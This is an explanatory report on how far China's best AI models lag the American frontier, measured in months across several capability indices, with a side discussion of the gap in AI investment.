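# How Far China Trails the Western AI Frontier, and Why It Invests Less

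## What is being compared when China is said to lag in AI?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the American companies lead. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier. Chinese investment in AI is also a small fraction of American investment. People use the word "behind" for both gaps, though one is in model capability and the other is in spending. Commentators often mention them together, as if lower investment explained the weaker models, which it might.

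### Making, running and releasing a model

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the company's largest model in the "3T class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

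An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's parameters during training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the model, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the material a little better each time. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks that a computer can check, until the model can hold a conversation, write software or carry out a job of many steps.

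All this takes compute, which is the processing power of specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run by the number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of March 2023. It estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many.

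Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of users. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 from the American company Anthropic (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Many chips can both train and run models, so a company with few chips has to divide them between serving customers and training its next model.

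A developer can keep a trained model in-house for months before anyone outside uses it. When it releases the model, it can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, either by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt it. (Journalists often call such models "open source", although most developers hold back the training data.) Moonshot did both with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It opened paid access on 23 October 2026 and published the parameters on 4 November, so the model's release date depends on which event is counted.

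Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so some organisations combine many of them into an index. Epoch AI fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to many benchmarks and gives each model one number. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

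Benchmark scores can mislead because developers know most of the popular tests and can tune a model to them. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its Seed 2.1 models in June 2026. In *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, an article for the Chinese outlet DoNews, 杨 (2026) gave special weight to their result on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark so new that developers had had little time to prepare a model for it.

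### The developers and their models

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several other companies, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build large models.

China has dozens of companies with competitive models. DeepSeek began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and Z.ai, still often called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot and MiniMax are also startups. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are large technology companies that fund their models from other businesses. Meituan, a food delivery company, also released a large model in June 2026.

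In these comparisons, "China" means the best Chinese model at the time. Many Chinese companies compete, so the company with the best model changes from one year to the next. Most Chinese developers lag by more than the national figure.

| Developer | Origin or main business | Leading or recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | AI company | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI (US) | AI company | GPT-6.2 Astra |
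| Google (US) | Search and advertising | Gemini 4 series |
| Moonshot AI (China) | AI startup | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) |
| Alibaba (China) | Online retail and cloud computing | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
| Z.ai (China) | University spin-off | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) |
| Tencent (China) | Games and messaging | Hunyuan 4 (November 2026) |
| DeepSeek (China) | Hedge-fund side project | V4.1 Flash (September 2026, updated in October) |
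| ByteDance (China) | Social media and video | Seed 2.1 (June 2026) |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the highest-scoring models on 3 December 2026 were Claude Fable 5.2 among closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro among open-weight models. Kimi may not be the best Chinese model, however. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November with scores near the top of coding benchmarks, above both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, points out that Alibaba kept the weights of this 2.4-trillion-parameter model closed, unlike those of its earlier flagships. A ranking of open-weight models therefore excludes it.

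Writers often conflate the comparison between open and closed models with the one between China and America, because most leading American models are closed and many leading Chinese ones are open. The two comparisons overlap a great deal, but there are exceptions, such as Qwen4-Max, a closed Chinese model, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's figures.

The remaining Chinese companies in the table are harder to compare because their latest releases are of different kinds. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its programming service, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Tencent's Hunyuan 4 was one of several autumn launches, along with the Kimi and Qwen models, described in Сизов's *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (2026). DeepSeek's October release was an update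 to one of its smaller models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026), so it would be unfair to treat it as the company's best effort.

### Why "Western" means American

When China is compared with "the West" in AI, the Western side is in practice American. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from a developer in the United States, although it lists models from Google DeepMind, Google's London-headquartered AI laboratory, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

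The French company Mistral, continental Europe's best-known developer, has been well behind the leaders. Its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores about 135 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3, which was already available, scores about 147. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released eight days before Mistral's model, scores about 139. This suggests that Mistral trailed a Chinese developer as well, although the margins of error for the Mistral and Qwen scores overlap. Epoch's finding rests on models up to the end of 2025, but an American model was still ahead a year later, when Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison.

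### Four meanings of "behind"

A country can trail in model capability, computing power, adoption or money. Chan's testimony treats these as partly separate contests, and China's position differs across them.

Comparisons of AI capability look at the best model on each side, usually a general-purpose model that works mainly with language and code. The order can change in narrower fields such as video generation, where ByteDance's Seedance is one of the most capable systems, according to Gul. Even among general-purpose models, the order depends on the tasks. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, which Willison compared with 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. By that measure, Kimi had overtaken Fable 5.1, an American flagship about two months old. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons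 over time, on which Kimi had only drawn level with Fable 5.1.

Computing power means the number and quality of the chips that a country's companies can use. The United States has a large advantage in computing power, partly because its government restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Chan thought that if everything came down to compute and the race to build human-level AI, the United States would have a decisive lead. But the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute varies. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 therefore used more than a hundred times as much compute, yet the two models are less than three points apart on Epoch's index, at 147 and 145. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, and Moonshot had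 the benefit of four more months of published research. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the compute gap to be as small as the capability gap.

Adoption means who uses the models and for what, and China leads on some measures of it. Chan reports that by April 2026 Chinese models had more total downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Gul reports that, within a year of their first release, models from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models. But nobody can download Claude or GPT, so download counts leave out the most capable American products, and OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from the company that made the model. American companies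 also earn far more from the use of their models. China's achievement in downloads shows that its models are popular with people who want something cheap and adaptable, but not that they are the best.

The last meaning is how much each country's investors and companies spend on AI. From here on, "lag" refers only to capability, measured in months. This report treats the difference in spending separately, as something to explain, to avoid assuming that one causes the other. A country could spend less because its models trail and attract fewer paying customers, or its models could trail because it spends less. Chip restrictions could also be holding down both.

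### The two main flows of money

Private AI investment is the money that venture-capital funds and other private investors pay for stakes in AI companies. Startups such as Anthropic and Moonshot use it to hire researchers and rent computing long before their sales cover the cost. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on its own long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. It comes chiefly from large technology companies with profits from other businesses. Alibaba, for example, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft's AI capital expenditure was about $80 billion in 2025 alone, by Chan's figures. Adding the two kinds of spending together can count the same dollars twice, because a startup that rents computing with its investors' money helps to pay for another company's data centre.

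Some AI spending is neither private investment nor capital expenditure in the ordinary sense, including the salaries of the people who build models at Google or ByteDance. State money is mostly outside both categories too. This matters more for China, where the government has set up a $138 billion national guidance fund, a state-backed fund that invests in favoured industries. A count of private investment would also normally leave out money that companies raise on a stock exchange, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all working towards selling shares to the public.

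## How is a difference between models turned into months?

Benchmarks produce scores, so analysts have to convert them into time to measure a lag. They usually test the models, put the results on a single scale, find the date when the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best one, and count the months since then. The choices they make along the way matter a great deal. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was about six weeks behind the American frontier on the day it came out by one set of choices and six months behind by another.

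### Scoring the models

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted that Kimi beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Such a count can't be converted into months because it leaves out how large each win was. It also depends on who picked the tests. Of Moonshot's 35, 24 covered either images or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a job with many steps. None covered cybersecurity or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. The results did support the narrower conclusion that Kimi's coding was comparable with that of the best American models.

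Independent testers choose the benchmarks themselves, ideally before they see any results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, committed to its list of benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It also controlled the token budgets and supporting software so that neither gave any model an advantage. Epoch AI combines its own tests with independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and relies on the other two sources to reduce the bias.

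### Putting the scores on one scale

A score of 60% shows more ability on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, and few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Once every new model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, its results no longer show which model is better. Educational testers faced a similar problem with students who had sat different exams, and developed item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

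CAISI uses the simplest version. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, which the student gets either right or wrong:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because each task has only one parameter, its difficulty.

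The analyst cannot observe θ or δ directly, so a computer estimates them by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of successes and failures. A model that completes tasks most others fail gets a high θ, and a task that only strong models complete gets a high δ. Because the formula uses only the difference between θ and δ, adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would not change the result, so the zero point is arbitrary.

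The size of the unit is arbitrary too. CAISI sets its scale so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. A model with even odds (50%) on a task would have a 75% chance if it were 200 points better and a 90% chance if it were 400 points better. The weights are still a matter of human judgement. CAISI counts its five domains equally, so cybersecurity affects the final figure as much as mathematics does.

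The Epoch Capabilities Index works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its answers to single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is what ECI adds to the one-parameter model. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain, it reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model slightly above that level completes most of them and a model slightly below completes few, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.

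Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because its scores rise more steeply, ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength more sharply but is useful over a narrower range of ability.

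Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to put all the models on one scale. If one model has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its results link the models that took only the easy test to those that took only the hard one. Ho and colleagues fitted their original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to those two, with a margin of error. The fit doesn't use release dates or assume that newer models are better, so any trend over time comes from the test results.

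ECI assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this is false, but keep the assumption because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. They found, for example, that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that involves images. Two models with the same ECI can therefore have different strengths, and a follower can catch up in coding while still trailing in mathematics.

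The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of benchmark scores, and the company chooses the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights in force when Kimi K3 came out as 34% for agentic tasks, 24% for coding, 24% for scientific reasoning and 18% for general knowledge and related skills. A ten-point gain on a benchmark with a 10% weight adds one point to the index, however easy or hard the benchmark is.

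scaling01 objects to both features, and points out that agentic and coding tasks together made up 58% of the total. On this view the index is a good measure of everyday usefulness and a poor one of general capability. That seems fair, although ECI isn't free of selection either, since somebody at Epoch decides which benchmarks to collect.

Scores on both scales also change after publication. Artificial Analysis has released seven more versions of its index since July 2026, including one in October that replaced several benchmarks and weighted each of the four categories at 25%. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions may differ because of the tests, not the models. ECI scores change whenever Epoch refits the index to new data. Claude Fable 5 scored 160 when scaling01 wrote in July and 162.5 on 1 September, although the model had not changed. Measuring a lag therefore requires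 scores for both countries from the same version of an index.

### Finding the date

There are two ways to express the distance in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower is expected to need to reach what the leader has now. People usually mean the backward-looking gap, because it doesn't require a forecast.

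The backward-looking gap is the distance in points divided by the leader's pace, and the forward-looking gap is the same distance divided by the follower's pace, so the two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. Suppose the follower is 7 ECI points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured at the frontier from September 2024 to June 2026. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, which is the backward-looking gap. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's present level, which is the forward-looking gap.

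Real progress is not that smooth. Developers release a model every few weeks or months, and rarely one with exactly the score the analyst is looking for. One solution is to bracket the Chinese model between two American models that set records when they came out, one scoring just below it and the other just above. American developers passed the Chinese model's level sometime between those two releases, so counting from the older one overstates the lag and counting from the newer one understates it. To get a single figure, the analyst can interpolate by placing the date between the two releases in proportion to the scores.

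The other solution is to fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure how many months apart the lines are. CAISI fitted such lines when it estimated that China was about eight months behind. scaling01 also prefers them, because they reflect the longer trend and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But scaling01 acknowledges that the answer depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chooses, and that a line fitted to years of data responds slowly when a country suddenly speeds up.

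Analysts must also decide what counts as having caught up, since every score has a margin of error. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China treats two models as equal if they are within one ECI point of each other. Epoch used a looser rule when it compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. It repeatedly resampled its benchmark data, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. That gave an average lag of four months. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months with the same models and test results.

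### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Epoch had not yet published an ECI for Kimi K3 when scaling01 measured its lag, so scaling01 used benchmark results from Epoch and Moonshot to compute a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The record-setting American model just below that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and the one just above was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 came out 161 days after the first and 133 days after the second, so its lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Interpolation puts the lag at the top of that range, because Kimi K3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.3 Codex. The fitted trend lines were 6.1 months apart.

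Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5, the earlier of the two, was released 37 days before Kimi. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored lower than Kimi, was released 49 days before it. The bracket for Kimi's lag is therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months. On this index, scaling01 drew the trend lines as S-shaped curves because scores cannot go above 100, and the lines were 2.9 months apart.

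| Lag of Kimi K3, in months | Bracket | Interpolated | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score) | 4.4–5.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The choice of index affects the estimated lag most. Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to ECI adds between three and four months, whichever method the analyst uses. Switching from interpolation to trend lines adds 0.8 months on ECI and 1.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. The choice of neighbouring model matters least, changing the estimate by less than a month on ECI and by under two weeks on the Artificial Analysis index.

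A bracket depends only on the order in which the models rank, so stretching or squeezing the scale would not change it. The two indices give different brackets because they disagree about which American models Kimi had overtaken. Kimi was ahead of everything older than Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but on ECI it was still behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which was more than four months old.

The mix of tests probably explains most of this. ECI includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, on which Kimi trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The Artificial Analysis index gave most of its weight to agentic and coding tasks, where Kimi was strong. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that Chinese developers can currently keep up on any test for which someone can build a matching training environment, including those in the Artificial Analysis index. Another of its articles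 suggests that the index may be somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier.

The indices also disagree about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open-weight model with the earliest closed model that has the same Artificial Analysis score. By that method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. Epoch's scores place it between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were released in October and November 2025, so by that measure it was seven to eight months behind.

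The effect of the trend lines has a different cause. Kimi K3 was a large improvement on earlier Chinese models, but a line through all of China's record-setters reflects only part of that improvement. Whether to count all of it depended on later Chinese models. If they were equally strong, the line was out of date. If not, Kimi K3 was an outlier.

Measuring from Kimi's own score to the American line avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's data for 1 September, Kimi K3 had risen to 157.3, a level the American trend line had passed around 10 February, so the lag is 5.1 months. Interpolating between the neighbouring models, which were still GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, gives 4.9 months, so the two methods nearly agree when they use the same index and score.

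All these figures are less exact than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, Kimi would rank below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. At the top, it would rank above GPT-5.4 Pro and just below GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. Even if the American scores were exactly right, the lag on ECI could be between about three and about eight months. That range includes the trend-line figure, but it only just reaches the 2.9 months from the Artificial Analysis trend lines and excludes that index's bracket.

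The gap also depends on the day it is measured. A backward-looking gap grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model in Epoch's September data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose level American developers had passed seven months earlier, in December 2025. Kimi K3 came out the next day, and the gap, measured the same way, fell to 4.4 months. Epoch therefore averages the daily gap in its comparison of the two countries. The figures in the table are for launch days, when the follower is closest.

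## What do the broad capability indices show?

Most estimates from the broad capability indices put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. In 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has usually given longer lags than Artificial Analysis scores, as it did for Kimi K3. But Epoch AI's averages range from three to seven months, because it has compared different groups of models and used different rules for deciding when one model has caught up to another.

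### Epoch's comparison of the two countries

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. Epoch averaged the daily gaps, treating scores within one point as equal. It left out the first model from each country, because its data begin in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier.

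The 14 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. When Epoch AI made the comparison, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Since then, the scores Epoch used on 1 September 2026 show that Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026 and that Kimi K3 is ten points above o3.

The average lag has changed little since then. Applying the one-point rule to the September scores gives an average of 6.0 to 7.3 months for January to August 2026. The lower figure measures the lag from the release of the American model that passed the Chinese score, and the higher one from the release of the last American record-holder the Chinese model had matched.

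Tiny differences in score can change these figures a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best Chinese model at the start of 2026, scored 1.04 points less than OpenAI's o3-pro. If it had scored 0.05 points higher, it would have counted as equal to o3-pro, and China's lag that January would have been almost two months shorter.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and writers often quote the results as if they were China's lag.

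In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average gap at 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or about 7 points (interval 0 to 14). This lag was half the seven-month average for China, even though the comparison covered almost the same period (January 2023 to October 2025).

Part of the reason is Meta, an American company that was then publishing the weights of its best models. Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. For about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini, there was no measurable gap between open and closed models, although China was still behind. Epoch also used a more generous rule for ties, counting an open model as having caught up whenever the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The scores are so noisy that even a difference of several points can be statistically insignificant.

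Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated the comparison for Epoch. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. This is close to a comparison between China and the United States, because the best open model was Chinese throughout. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than any Chinese open model, but it came out nine days before the period ended.

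According to Epoch AI, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. If that relationship still held, the 8-point gap would mean that the leading closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones could.

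### Why 8 points became four months

An estimate of four months looks far too short for an 8-point gap. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, so 8 points should equal about seven months. Epoch AI itself compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's lenient rule for ties, which counts an open model as tied if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the reruns. The lag in points uses the central scores and makes no such allowance, so Epoch measured the full gap in points but only part of it in months.

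On 28 May 2026, the last day of the period, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. By their central scores, American developers had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi was 6.3 months behind. But Kimi's margin of error overlapped widely with that of GPT-5.2 Pro, which had set a record of 154.2 in December. If beating GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the reruns is enough for Kimi to count as its equal, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released the next record-setting model, and falls to 3.7 months.

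Epoch's average lag, based on central scores, is six months. The remaining month or so comes from the frontier's uneven pace. The record rose by more than 11 points in the six and a half months between October 2025 and April 2026, considerably faster than 14 points a year, so American developers had covered the last 8 points in less time than usual.

Six months is the better estimate of how old the equivalent American model is. The four-month figure only measures how recent an American model must be to be clearly distinguishable from the best open model in the test results. Wider margins of error would shorten that lag even if the open models were no better.

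### Estimates from Artificial Analysis scores

The 3.4-month lag that yaroslavvb found for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 is one of 23 in the series, which has a lag for each open model that set a record. The lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the shortest lag, having matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 about two months after Anthropic released it. On ECI, however, it scores slightly below GPT-5, which is eight and a half months older. That gap is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months.

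The longest lag in yaroslavvb's comparison is for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which is matched with Claude 3 Opus, a model nearly ten months older. The lag is shorter on ECI, where DeepSeek-V3 scores well above Claude 3 Opus and American developers had passed its level only three and a half months earlier, with o1-mini. So Artificial Analysis rates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 more favorably than ECI does, but this isn't true of every open model.

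In the most recent estimate, Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Each count runs from the release of an American model to the day of the calculation. Ergo's count starts on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Kimi's 93-day lag is counted from 1 September. It includes the 41 days that passed after Moonshot opened paid access to the model on 23 October, so Kimi was only 52 days behind at launch. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) presents the 93 days as the time Kimi needed to reach the American level, which makes its progress look slower than it was. If Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, which Raschka's ranking leaves out, is better than Kimi, China's lag on these scores was shorter than three months.

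Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), published in June, drew a straight line through the earlier gaps on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that open models would catch up around 3 December 2026. There was still a gap on that date, the day of Raschka's calculation.

Version changes make the main Artificial Analysis index much harder to compare over time. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in October, although neither company had released a worse model.

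The gap in points is just as hard to track. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro was second in October, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, which probably explains much of the change, but another revision of the index could also have stretched the scale.

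Rankings based on real use are less favourable to Kimi than its second place in October. Agent Arena compares models on jobs that people have given to AI agents. It tracks whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise or complain, how the model responds to corrections and how often its commands fail. 问舟 reported in November that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions (问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Little can be inferred from this rank about how many months Kimi is behind, since one American company can occupy several places with versions of the same model. But it suggests that fewer American models trail Kimi in everyday agentic work than the October index scores implied.

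### Chinese scores against the newest American record

Kimi K3 still has the highest Chinese score in Epoch's September data, at 157.3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, from early August, has 156.4, and the mid-August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 155.2. The American model Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored far higher, setting a record of 174, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

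Fable 5.2 scored almost 17 points higher than Kimi K3. American developers had passed Kimi K3's score with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, about eight months before Fable 5.2 came out. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year gives more than 14 months, which is too long because the frontier had sped up. Epoch's trend line predicted a score of about 168 for mid-November, and Fable 5.2's 174 was at the very top of the trend's 90% prediction interval.

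Even eight months is more of an upper limit than an estimate, because it compares a Chinese model from July with an American one from November. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and it did much better than K3 on Agent Arena. Qwen4-Max followed in November. If a newer Chinese model improved on K3's ECI, the lag would be shorter. The 174 comes from a later fit of the index than the 157.3, so the gap in points is only approximate.

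Epoch AI's newest lag estimate, dated 16 October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. *Open-weight models* puts the gap there at six to seven months. Epoch calculates it from a separate cyber index that includes many benchmarks the general ECI leaves out, so it cannot be used as an overall figure.

All the ECI estimates of the gap may be somewhat too low. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

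### Gaps given as percentages

Some widely quoted figures express the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, and Caixin Global (2026) summarised the finding by saying the gap had largely closed.

Stanford takes this comparison from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the probability that a voter prefers its answer is

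P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The leading models had ratings near 1,500, so the 2.7% gap was about 40 points. Putting d = 40 into the formula gives 0.557, which means voters would choose the American model's answer over the Chinese model's about 56% of the time.

That is a small lead, but 2.7% is a poor way to express it, because the ratings have no true zero and only the differences between them matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters' predicted choices would stay the same, but the gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Percentages can also be absurdly large. On AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark from Artificial Analysis that uses similar ratings, Kimi K3 scored 1,543 and Kimi K2.6 scored 816. K3's 89% higher rating does not mean it is 89% more capable.

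Voters' preferences are also a limited test of capability. Many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote on those depends on style. A model could be far better at research mathematics and gain very little from it on Arena.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6% in June 2026, and a figure of roughly 3% followed in October. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro in between, so a narrower gap is plausible. But what either percentage means depends on the scale used. On Arena's scale, a 6% lead would mean that voters preferred the American model a little over 60% of the time. On ECI, 6% of the leading American score in June would be almost 10 points, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. For the same reason, the percentages alone don't show whether Stanford's 2.7% in March and Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% in June describe different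 gaps.

### The estimates side by side

The lags in months below are all backward-looking. The percentages at the bottom have no equivalent in months.

| Source | Date | Models compared | Scale and rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI, equal if within one point | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's scores | September 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, January to August 2026 | ECI, equal if within one point | 6.0 to 7.3 months on average |
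| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | ECI, equal if not significantly different | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI, equal if ahead in 5% of reruns | 4 months (6 by central scores), 8 points |
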